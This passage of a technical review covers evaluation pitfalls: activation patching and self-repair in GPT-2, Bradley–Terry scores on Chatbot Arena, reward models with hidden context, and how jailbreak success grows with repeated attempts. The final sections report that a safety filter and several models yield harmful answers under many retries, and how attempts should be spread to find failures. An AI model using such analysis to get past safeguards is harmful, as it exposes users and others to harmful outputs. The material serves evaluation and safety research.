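so NIE = PIE + INT. The interaction term INT is the amount by which the component's effect changes with the state of everything else. Researchers usually rank components by noising, so their rankings include it.

In the first two-head network, each head has an NIE of 0, a PIE of 4 and an INT of −4. In the second, each head has an NIE of 4, a PIE of 0 and an INT of +4. INT has the opposite sign to the pair's interaction in both networks because INT is the head's effect with its partner minus its effect without its partner, while the pair's interaction subtracts them in the reverse order.

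INT would be zero if later layers simply added up what they receive. But in a transformer the residual stream carries information past every component, and later layers combine it nonlinearly with the component's output. Let m be the change in the component's output between the two prompts and b the change in everything that bypasses it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = mᵀHb,

where H contains the second derivatives of the logit difference with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction therefore tends to be small when the two prompts are similar, and it disappears if the rest of the network is linear in that region.

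Their experiments support this. They ranked all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small by NIE and by PIE. The rank correlation was 0.996 on verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one word. On the sentences about John and Mary, it was 0.51 when the altered prompt used three unrelated names, and it fell to 0.15 on the same sentences in GPT-2 medium. Four heads in GPT-2 small show how far the two measures can differ.

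| Head | Role | PIE (rank) | NIE (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Copies the right name | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Copies the right name | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 5.5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| 10.7 | Pushes away from the right name | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

Noising suggests that head 9.6 harms the task, although restoring it in the altered run helps more than restoring any other head except 9.9.

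Single effects also fail to predict the effect of ablating a group of components together. The joint effect is the sum of the single effects plus an interaction term for every pair, trio and larger subset. In GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing a later year, ablating one early feed-forward block lowers the score by 0.374, and ablating the next lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum.

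A group's effect can change sign depending on what else is ablated. On the sentences about John and Mary, ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads therefore lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by about 1.1 when the circuit is already ablated. This affects faithfulness scores too, since they measure a circuit with everything else ablated.

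### Attempts to remove the interaction

Ranking by PIE removes the interaction from each score but misses heads that have an effect only in combination. Nine heads in the GPT-2 circuit help detect that a name has occurred twice. All nine rank in the top 26 by NIE, but only head 5.5 does by PIE. The altered prompt contains no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads still leaves the others with no repetition to detect.

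Using more similar prompts shrinks the interaction, but it also narrows what the experiment can find. When the altered sentence only swaps the two names, the NIE and PIE rankings have a correlation of 0.92. However, the altered sentence still repeats a name in the same place, so patching has little effect on how the model detects repetition. Four of the nine heads that detect repetition, including head 5.5, then drop out of the top 26.

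A head's INT value doesn't show which other heads it interacts with. Heads that detect repetition and heads that push the model away from the right name both have positive values, but they interact in opposite ways with the four heads that suppress attention to the repeated name. Ablating one of those four makes the detecting heads less useful and the harmful heads less harmful.

Testing every combination would settle the matter, but it is impractical. Even the 26 heads of this small circuit form 67 million subsets.

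Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend using the interaction as a diagnostic. A large value indicates that a component's effect depends on the prompt or on other components, and its sign is a clue to the component's role. The team could interpret the signs in GPT-2 because Wang and colleagues had already identified the roles by ablating groups of heads. Researchers studying a new circuit would not know the roles in advance.

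An INT near zero also doesn't rule out interactions, because a head's interactions with different components can offset one another. Head 11.2 has an INT of only 0.002, but removing the three heads that copy the correct name changes its effect from −0.36 to +0.24.

### Self-repair

Researchers first noticed these effects as self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one. Wang and colleagues ablated all three name-copying heads at once and found that the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, had made up for most of the loss. The team suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network.

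In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they ablated whole middle layers as the model completed factual statements, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. The amount of self-repair varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. They warn that averaging over the full dataset hides much of this variation.

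Some self-repair requires no backup. Ablating a head usually shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation then scales up what remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute up to about 30% of self-repair to this rescaling. Another cause is a later neuron that partly cancels the head's output. If the head adds 1 to a logit and the neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions and the logit falls by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that two heads that cancel earlier outputs in this way, 10.7 and 11.10, account for 39% of the self-repair after ablation of the name-copying heads.

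*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations more directly by removing the three name-copying heads from GPT-2 small. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups' response does part of the repair.

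They also ranked heads by how much each head's ablation effect grew after the name-copying heads were removed. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with at most 67% for scores from the intact model. However, researchers must first choose which components to remove. On other mechanisms, the scores agreed only weakly with a separate measure of repair (average rank correlation 0.12).

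Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked whether compensating components switch on after damage or are active all along. They studied true-or-false questions in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers changed these neurons' signal in steps, from its normal value to its value for the opposite answer, instead of deleting the neurons. A reserve component would do nothing until the signal fell below some level, whereas a component that always opposes the signal would respond in proportion to the change.

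Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of these opposed it. The responses were nearly linear, and lines fitted at three signal levels predicted the responses at intermediate levels fairly well. This suggests that much apparent self-repair occurs because later components stop opposing a signal once it is removed. Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups respond more as more name-copying heads are removed is compatible with this view. But Ahmad and colleagues studied only one kind of question in these models, and other smooth curves might fit as well as a line.

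### Averaged activations that no input produces

Ablation can also mislead because of the value researchers substitute for the original activation. Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation because zero is arbitrary and later layers may rely on a component's usual output. But a mean can be just as artificial. If a neuron's activation is 0 on half of the prompts and 10 on the rest, its mean of 5 never occurs. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument by Chan and colleagues that zeros and means both take a model too far from activations it could have.

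Ahmad and colleagues point out that mean ablation may remove a signal on average but not on every pair of prompts. Suppose a neuron's mean activation is 4. If its activation is 2 on a true statement and 6 on the matching false one, the mean is exactly halfway between them, so mean ablation removes the signal. If the activations are 5.0 and 5.2, the halfway point is 5.1. The mean is 1.1 below that point, while the activation for the true statement is only 0.1 below it, so mean ablation makes the neuron's signal for "true" eleven times as strong.

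An average difference between two classes can cause a subtler problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, built a tiny network to demonstrate it. The network receives four activations, h₁ to h₄, and passes them to three units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

- first unit: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
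- second unit: h₂ − 0.5
- third unit: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network chooses class A if the outputs add up to more than zero. Class A has two natural states, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The mean of class A minus the mean of class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The table shows the result of adding this vector to each class B state.

| State | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Total |
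|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first state plus the vector | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second state plus the vector | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mean of the two A states | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both class B states change to class A, but the first changes only because of the third unit, which is inactive on every natural input. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the network uses this direction to tell the classes apart. The mean of the two class A states is also not in class A, because its total is zero.

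Steering vectors are often mean differences of this kind, so a vector that changes a model's behaviour may work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. That pathway can have side effects that a test misses. In an extended version of the network, the same patch produced class A in some contexts and a third class in others, including contexts that would not naturally lead to that class.

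Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including mean-difference patching, moved the activations of real models away from their natural distribution. This doesn't necessarily invalidate the results, because the deviation may not affect later layers. Even activations taken from real prompts can produce an unnatural state when parts of two states are combined, since those parts may never occur together. Grant and colleagues reduced the deviation by adding a training objective to one of the methods, but they acknowledge that smaller deviations can still activate hidden pathways.

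### What a ranking can still do

A ranking by average effect is still useful for finding components to study. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stay near the top even if self-repair hides part of their effect. The ranking is less certain for components near the cut-off. Head 9.6 is a more serious exception, because noising moves it from near the top of the list to near the bottom.

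Ranking in both directions catches more of these cases. Of the 26 heads in the GPT-2 circuit, 19 are in the top 26 by NIE and 14 are in the top 26 by PIE, but 23 are in at least one of the two lists. The other three, which include 10.7 and 11.10, are at or near the bottom of both rankings because they push strongly towards the wrong name, so a researcher who also checked the most negative scores would find them. The combined list is longer, however, and includes up to 19 heads that don't belong to the circuit.

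A high noising score shows that ablating the component alone changes the output on these prompts, given the chosen replacement. A component with a low score may still be important, and the sum of several components' scores doesn't predict the effect of removing them together. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend patching components one at a time to form a hypothesis, then patching many at once to test it.

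## Win rates and Bradley–Terry scores

Interpretability researchers can compute a score for each prompt, such as a logit difference. Open-ended answers often have no agreed score, so evaluators ask people or other language models which of two answers is better. Each prompt then gives a win or a loss against another model, and the average over prompts is the win rate. On the website Chatbot Arena, a user submits a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site combines the votes of all users on all prompts into one score per model.

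### From votes to scores

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model i a score sᵢ and assumes that

log-odds that i beats j = sᵢ − sⱼ.

Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predicted win rates, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Arena scales the scores so that a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. A 25-point lead then means a win rate of 54%.

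Bradley–Terry scores also predict results between models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the odds multiply (7/3 × 7/3 = 5.44), so A should beat C 84% of the time. Raw win rates come with no rule for making such predictions, and Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that these rates ignore how strong each model's opponents were.

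To fit the model, one looks for the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, describe how Arena weights each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site selects that pair of models. Every pair then counts about equally. At the best fit, each model's predicted wins match its actual wins:

Σⱼ σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ.

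Here σ is the logistic function, wᵢⱼ is the share of votes that model i wins against model j, and both sums run over all of i's opponents. With ½ added to each side for an imaginary match between model i and itself, the left side is larger for models with higher scores, so the right side must be too. The fitted scores therefore rank the models by their average win rate against all the others, which voting theorists call a Borda count.

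### Pooled scores and per-prompt scores

A score fitted to pooled votes differs from the average of the scores fitted to each prompt separately. Suppose models X and Y are each compared with model Z on two equally common kinds of prompt.

| | First kind | Second kind | Average win rate | Mean log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X against Z | 99% | 30% | 64.5% | 1.87 |
| Y against Z | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.85 |

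Y wins more often, but X has the higher mean log-odds because log-odds stretch the gap between 70% and 99%. With Z's score set to 0, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled votes gives X a score of 0.60 and Y a score of 0.85. The per-prompt scores average 1.87 for X and 0.85 for Y. The pooled scores are marginal log-odds and the per-prompt scores are conditional log-odds, and the odds ratio is called non-collapsible because the marginal value can differ from the average of the conditional ones.

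The pooled scores imply that X would beat Y only 44% of the time. But if the Bradley–Terry model holds on each kind of prompt, X beats Y 97.7% of the time on the first kind and 15.5% on the second, or 56.6% overall. If the leaderboard then collects equal numbers of votes on all three pairs, X's average win rate is 61% and Y's is 57%, so X moves into first place. The order of X and Y depends on whether the votes include direct comparisons between them, even though neither model has changed.

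A changing mix of prompts can have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task, with 1,000 votes mostly on the first kind and then 1,000 mostly on the second. One model, for example, beat another 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% on the second. When they withdrew one of the four models halfway through, the final ranking changed because that model's score reflected only the earlier mix. On the real site, the share of prompts in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025, and Arena had, without announcing it, almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models.

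### A leaderboard for each prompt

Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, estimate scores for individual prompts. They take a small language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a score for each of 130 chatbots, and train it on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. Given a prompt z, it predicts

log-odds that i beats j on prompt z = sᵢ(z) − sⱼ(z).

If the scores are the same for every prompt, this is the ordinary leaderboard.

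Users usually want a ranking for many prompts, such as everything a company's customers have asked. The win rate over those prompts is the average of σ(sᵢ(z) − sⱼ(z)). As Frick and colleagues note, this average no longer follows a simple logistic model. In the example with X, Y and Z, the three averaged win rates are 64.5%, 70% and 56.6%, but the first two would require the third to be 44%, so no single set of scores can produce all three.

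Frick and colleagues therefore fit a new Bradley–Terry model that comes as close as possible. For every prompt and every pair of models, they compare the predicted probability p with the probability q that the new scores imply, and choose the scores that minimise the average of

−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)].

They don't need to simulate any votes, because the formula uses the probabilities directly. If the per-prompt predictions are correct, the result is what an unlimited number of real votes on those prompts would give.

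In an appendix, Frick and colleagues consider the simpler method of averaging each chatbot's scores over the prompts. This gives the correct mean log-odds, but they reject it because a chatbot with a higher average score isn't necessarily more likely to win on average, and because the averaged scores have no simple relationship to the win rate. In the example, the two methods give the following win rates.

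| Pair | True average | Refitted scores | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 56.6% | 52.7% | 73.6% |
| X against Z | 64.5% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| Y against Z | 70.0% | 66.1% | 70.0% |

The refitted scores reproduce each model's average win rate over its two opponents, but their predicted win rate for every pair is off by about 4 points. They also imply that X beats Z more often than Y does, when X beats Z less often. Averaging the scores overstates X's win rate by 17 points against Y and by 22 against Z.

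To test the per-prompt scores, Frick and colleagues used them to predict 41,507 held-out votes. They compared their method with the ordinary leaderboard and with a rule that gave every outcome the same probability. The best per-prompt model improved on the leaderboard by several times as much as the leaderboard improved on the equal-probability rule. Much of what determines a vote therefore depends on the prompt, and a single score per chatbot leaves it out.

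They also built a router, which sends each prompt to the chatbot with the highest predicted score, and entered it on Arena in January 2025 as if it were a model. The best version scored 1389, and the strongest single chatbot it could choose scored 1364. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that lead corresponds to a win rate of only 54%. In the category where each did worst, the lead was 51 points, or a win rate of 57%. The chatbots are now out of date, but the result shows that no single chatbot was best for every prompt.

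Arena prompts usually receive only one vote, so a predicted ranking for a single prompt is hard to check against real votes. Frick and colleagues checked groups of prompts instead. For prompts in Chinese and for mathematics, the combined predictions for 100 to 250 prompts were nearly as close to the rankings from real votes as the available data allowed. A separate leaderboard for a narrow topic would need far more data. Only 0.6% of Arena prompts involve SQL, a database language, and Frick and colleagues estimate that collecting enough of them for a stable ranking would take around a million votes in total.

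### Win rates at equal length

Judges, especially language models, tend to favour longer answers, so a developer can raise a chatbot's win rate by making it write more. In 2024, Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto proposed a length-controlled win rate for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares each chatbot's answers with those of a fixed baseline. They fit a logistic model of the judge's choice that includes the difference in length between the two answers. They then set that difference to zero, predict the probability of a win on every prompt, and average the probabilities.

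This is a form of standardization. Suppose a chatbot wins 90% of the time on half the prompts and 50% on the rest, and its longer answers add 1 to its log-odds of winning on every prompt. At equal length, the two win rates would be 77% and 27%, so the average would fall from 70% to 52%. Subtracting 1 from the log-odds of the 70% average would give 46%, which is too low.

Arena has a related option called style control. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes it as adding length and formatting to the statistical model of each comparison. Style control adjusts the chatbots' scores, whereas the length-controlled win rate is an average probability.

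Both adjustments control for something that the choice of chatbot affects, so they can remove a real benefit, such as when a longer answer wins because it includes a necessary step. The length-controlled figure estimates how often the chatbot would win if length gave neither side an advantage, not how much users like the answers they get.

### Hidden context

Developers use the Bradley–Terry model to train chatbots as well as to rank them. They collect votes on pairs of answers, fit a reward model that scores any answer, and train the chatbot to get high scores. The votes may depend on information the reward model doesn't receive, such as who voted or what instructions the voter had. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this information hidden context and proves that, given unlimited votes on randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores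 then rank the alternatives by Borda count.

This ranking can differ from majority choice. Suppose A wins 51% of votes against B and 51% against C, while B wins 90% against C. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B gets the highest score because its average win rate is 69.5% and A's is 51%. According to *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026), the standard training objective favours the majority's preferred answer for one pair in one context, but when combined over many pairs and contexts, it behaves like a Borda count and may not choose an option that would beat every other one.

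Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if the hidden context shifts each alternative's value at random, independently and with the same distribution for all of them, and that distribution isn't too unusual. Without such a condition, the two rankings can disagree even when a majority prefers the alternative with the higher average benefit in every pair. They also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

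They tested a realistic case using data from Anthropic. Half of the votes were for the more helpful of two answers and half were for the more harmless one, and the reward model had no information about which votes were which. They then gave three reward models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts. In each pair, one answer was safe and the other complied with the harmful request.

| Votes used in training | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness votes |
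|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model is nearly as accurate on helpfulness as the first model, but it scores the harmful answer higher in a quarter of the pairs, while the harmlessness model rarely does. Because the combined model gives each answer a single score, helpfulness can compensate for harm.

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide distribution suggests that voters judged the answer by different standards. In one version, ranking answers by the bottom 1% of the distribution rather than its mean reduced the share of harmful choices from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

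### Wins without margins

A vote records which answer is better but not by how much. Suppose one system scores 1 on 70% of tasks and 0 on the rest, while another always scores 0.85. The first has the lower mean score (0.70), but it wins 70% of the comparisons. If the zeros are dangerous failures, the more dangerous system has the higher win rate.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to criticise rankings of robot control systems. System A scores 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, system B scores 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0, and system C scores 0.8 or 0.9 with equal probability. C has the highest mean, but B wins about 70% of its comparisons against each of the others, so a Bradley–Terry model ranks B first. More data makes this worse, because the confidence intervals shrink around an order that disagrees with the means.

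A vote also counts the same whether the voter's preference is strong or weak. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about it and the other 20% gain 10. The average user gains 1.2 units, but 80% of the votes go against mentioning the grant, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

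Mean scores avoid this problem only if the scale is meaningful. An evaluator has to decide whether one dangerous answer matters as much as ten dull ones, and people who rate answers from 1 to 10 may use the numbers differently. Badithela and colleagues accept that Bradley–Terry scores are useful for chatbots, because the quality of an answer is hard to measure directly. They object to using the scores for robots, where the evaluator has recorded how much of each task the robot completed. The same objection applies to safety tests that grade the severity of each answer, since converting those grades into wins discards information.

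### Cycles

Pooled votes can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, even if the models have a clear order from best to worst on every prompt. Suppose there are three kinds of prompt, and the better model on each prompt always wins.

| Prompts | Share | Order from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40% | A, B, C |
| Writing | 30% | B, C, A |
| Mathematics | 30% | C, A, B |

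A beats B on coding and mathematics, which is 70% of the prompts. B beats C on coding and writing, also 70%. C beats A on writing and mathematics, which is 60%. The average win rates are 55% for A, 50% for B and 45% for C, so the leaderboard ranks them in that order. A user choosing between A and C would conclude that A is better, although C wins 60% of the comparisons between them. If the site withdrew B and refitted the scores, C would move above A.

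All three models would have the same score if the three kinds of prompt were equally common. The scores would predict a 50% win rate for every pair, but the true rates are 67% and 33%. Equal scores can therefore hide large differences that go in opposite directions on different prompts.

Cycles don't seem to matter much on Arena, though. Bakshi and colleagues found that models of the votes that can represent cycles predicted new votes almost no better than ordinary Bradley–Terry scores. Popular chatbots may differ mostly in overall quality, with specialised strengths too small to reverse the pooled result. Cycles might matter more on a leaderboard of narrow specialists.

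### Different populations, identical votes

Even a full table of pairwise win rates doesn't determine what users want. Haghtalab and colleagues show this with two populations that rank six models, a to f, and produce the same win rates. In the first, 60% of users rank the models in alphabetical order and 40% rank them in reverse. The second has ten equal groups, each with its own ranking.

| | First population | Second population |
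|---|---|---|
| Vote between any two models | 60% to 40% for the earlier letter | 60% to 40% for the earlier letter |
| Bradley–Terry order | a, b, c, d, e, f | a, b, c, d, e, f |
| Users whose favourite is a, b or c | 60% | 100% |
| Users whose favourite is f | 40% | 0% |

Suppose each user tries the top three models on the leaderboard. In the first population, 40% of users find only the three models they like least, and replacing one of those models with f would help them. In the second, every user finds their favourite and ranks f fourth, so the same replacement would help nobody. If each vote comes from a different person, collecting more votes cannot distinguish the two populations, because the votes do not record which preferences belong to the same person.

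Haghtalab and colleagues propose local stability, a standard from the theory of elections. A list of k models is locally stable if no more than 1/k of users prefer the same excluded model to everything on the list. In the first population, the top three fail because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to a, b and c. In the second, the top three pass because every user's favourite is on the list.

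They tested Arena's method on simulated users based on real votes. They took the top 20 models from a release of about 140,000 votes and computed a Bradley–Terry ranking for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. They then generated users whose rankings varied randomly around one of these 20 rankings. When the users in each category were very similar, the overall Bradley–Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and the top five. With moderate variation, only the top five failed, and with wide variation every list passed. Two new methods, which favour models liked by users whom the list doesn't yet serve well, passed in every case.

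This shows that the problem can occur with preferences like those on Arena, but it doesn't measure how many real users the leaderboard serves badly. The simulation assumes that each person's preferences resemble those in one category, while a real person may ask about both code and poetry. The new methods need several votes from each user on pairs chosen based on earlier answers, so Haghtalab and colleagues could not run them on the existing votes.

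### Why the ranking barely moves

In defence of pooled scores, one of their known errors hardly affects the ranking. Bakshi and colleagues looked for this error in 1.8 million votes on 129 models, which Arena collected between April 2023 and August 2024. They allowed the size of a score gap's effect to depend on how closely two models are related:

log-odds that i beats j = k(sᵢ − sⱼ).

For unrelated models, k is 1. A larger k means that votes are more decisive than the scores imply.

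| Kind of pair | k without ties | k with each tie as half a win |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.19 |
| Sizes in one generation | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Other models from one developer | 1.12 | 1.06 |

The middle column uses the 1.14 million votes left after the researchers removed ties and pairs with few votes. The last column follows Arena's own rule for ties. With a k of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%. Llama 3 70B, for example, beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 votes, while their results against other models implied a win rate of 60.3%. In a smaller set of votes from 2025, k was also above 1, with values between 1.15 and 1.24 when ties were left out.

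Averaging over prompts may explain part of this. Two unrelated models are likely to have different strengths, so the log-odds between them vary widely from prompt to prompt, and pooling the prompts shrinks the log-odds. Two versions of one model tend to do well on the same prompts, so pooling shrinks their log-odds less. By the earlier approximation for non-collapsible odds ratios, k would be 1.37 if the per-prompt log-odds had a standard deviation of about 1.6 for unrelated models and zero for two versions of one model.

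Bakshi and colleagues found some support for this in a separate experiment, where language models judged answers to 200 prompts. The win rates of two versions of the same model had a correlation of 0.35 across prompts, compared with 0.09 for unrelated models. However, letting the Arena scores vary between 20 topics didn't remove the effect. The effect could still come from differences between prompts within a topic, or from users who disagree about features that related models share. Two answers that differ in only a few details may also be easier to choose between.

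Correcting the error left the leaderboard almost unchanged. The new scores had a rank correlation of 0.9999 with the old ones. Scores changed by 2.2 points on average and never by more than 8, and no two related models swapped places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so errors in the other 11% had little influence on any model's position.

This supports using pooled scores to rank models by how often they win on Arena's own mix of prompts and opponents. It doesn't answer the objections about margins or minorities, because the corrected scores come from the same votes and still give each model a single position. It also doesn't conflict with the large gain that Frick and colleagues found in predicting votes, because their method uses the prompt, while this correction uses only the relationship between the models.

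The error matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes between the two versions were enough to estimate the win rate to within about 3 percentage points. Estimates from votes comparing the versions with other models were about 2.5 points off, however many votes they used. A developer who needs a more precise answer therefore has to compare the two versions directly.

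## Repeated attempts and rare failures

A win rate, like most of the other averages discussed so far, describes one attempt at each prompt. But users can ask again when they dislike an answer, and attackers can automate thousands of attempts. As with Anthropic's filter, the average failure rate alone doesn't show whether retrying a prompt will help.

Suppose two models each fail on 1% of attempts. The first fails 1% of the time on every prompt. The second always fails on 1% of prompts and never fails on the rest.

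| | Fails 1% of the time on every prompt | Always fails on 1% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per 100 attempts | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure on 100 fresh prompts, each tried once | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Share of prompts that fail at least once in 100 tries each | 63.4% | 1% |

Either model has a 1% chance of failing on a fresh prompt drawn at random, so its chance of failing at least once on 100 such prompts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%.

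Let pᵢ be the chance of failure on one attempt at prompt i, and p̄ its average over the target mix. On n fresh prompts, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p̄)ⁿ, which depends only on the average. After k independent tries at every prompt, the share of prompts that have failed at least once is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. This can lie anywhere from p̄, if each prompt either always fails or never does, to 1 − (1 − p̄)ᵏ, if every prompt has the same chance of failure. Anthropic's filter let through 4.4% of jailbreaking prompts, so the share that would get through at least once in 100 tries could be anywhere from 4.4% to 98.9%.

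The number of failing prompts found also depends on how the tester spreads the attempts. A tester who tries 10,000 prompts once each will find about 100 failing prompts in either model. A tester who uses the same 10,000 attempts but stays on each prompt until it fails will also find about 100 in the first model. In the second, this tester has a 99% chance of starting on a safe prompt, spending every attempt on it and finding none. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same choice for problems with checkable answers, such as programming tasks. It proves that, for any spread of difficulty, the best way to divide independent attempts is to try every unsolved problem once before returning to any of them.

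### Failures that appear after thousands of samples

Real models lie between the two extremes. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak. It first took one answer per request, with the model always choosing its most probable token, and then randomly sampled 10,000 answers per request.

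| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If Llama 3.1 8B had a 1.6% chance of a harmful answer on every request, nearly all 313 requests would have produced one within 10,000 samples. If it always failed on the same 1.6% of requests and never on the others, the share with a harmful answer after 10,000 samples would also be 1.6%. The observed 74% means that many requests have a small chance of a harmful answer, while others have a chance too small to detect. The number of samples also affects which model looks safer. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen at first, but to more after 1,000 samples each.

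When a single harmful answer among thousands counts as a failure, the result is very sensitive to errors by the judge, in this case a language model trained to score harm. If the judge flags one in 10,000 harmless answers, it will flag at least one answer on 63% of requests even if the model never gives a harmful one. The judge's error rate on Olmo's answers must have been lower, since it flagged an answer on only 17.9% of requests, but the rate may differ between models. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges of this kind make mistakes.

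### From exponential curves to a power law

Averaging over prompts also changes the shape of the curve of risk against number of attempts. Most of this research concerns attempts to solve a problem or jailbreak a model, so "success" here means a correct solution or a harmful answer. If each attempt at a single prompt has probability p of success, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially as k grows. The average of this chance over many prompts can fall much more slowly. The table compares two single prompts with a set of prompts whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

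| Attempts | No success yet, p = 0.1 | No success yet, p = 0.01 | Average, p spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.1 |
| 99 | 0.00003 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| 999 | below 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.00004 | 0.001 |

In the last column, the average is exactly 1/(k + 1), so ten times as many attempts leave about a tenth as many prompts without a success. The easy prompts succeed early, so the remaining ones are increasingly hard. After 98 failed attempts, the average chance of success on the next attempt at a remaining prompt is 1%, down from 50% at the start.

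The general result depends on how many prompts have success rates close to zero. Suppose the density of success rates is approximately Cpᵇ⁻¹ for small p, where C and b are positive constants. The average share without a success is the integral of (1 − p)ᵏ times this density. Meir and colleagues give a short derivation, which substitutes z = pk. For large k, (1 − z/k)ᵏ approaches e⁻ᶻ, so the integral becomes

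C k⁻ᵇ ∫ e⁻ᶻ zᵇ⁻¹ dz = C Γ(b) k⁻ᵇ,

where the integral runs from zero to infinity and Γ is the gamma function. The average therefore falls as a power of k. An even spread has C = 1 and b = 1, which gives 1/k and agrees with the table.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, prove that a density of this form near zero makes the negative logarithm of the average success rate fall as k⁻ᵇ. They also prove that, under mild conditions, only such a density can produce a power law with exponent b. The negative logarithm is almost equal to the share without a success when that share is small.

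The data came from two earlier studies. In one, Pythia models attempted 128 mathematics problems. In the other, attackers tried to jailbreak Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B with 159 prompts from HarmBench. The curve for each problem or prompt fell exponentially as the number of attempts grew. The average curves followed power laws, except for Llama's, which fell faster than any power law. Attackers had succeeded against Llama on every prompt within the number of attempts allowed, so no prompt had the very low success rate that a power law requires.

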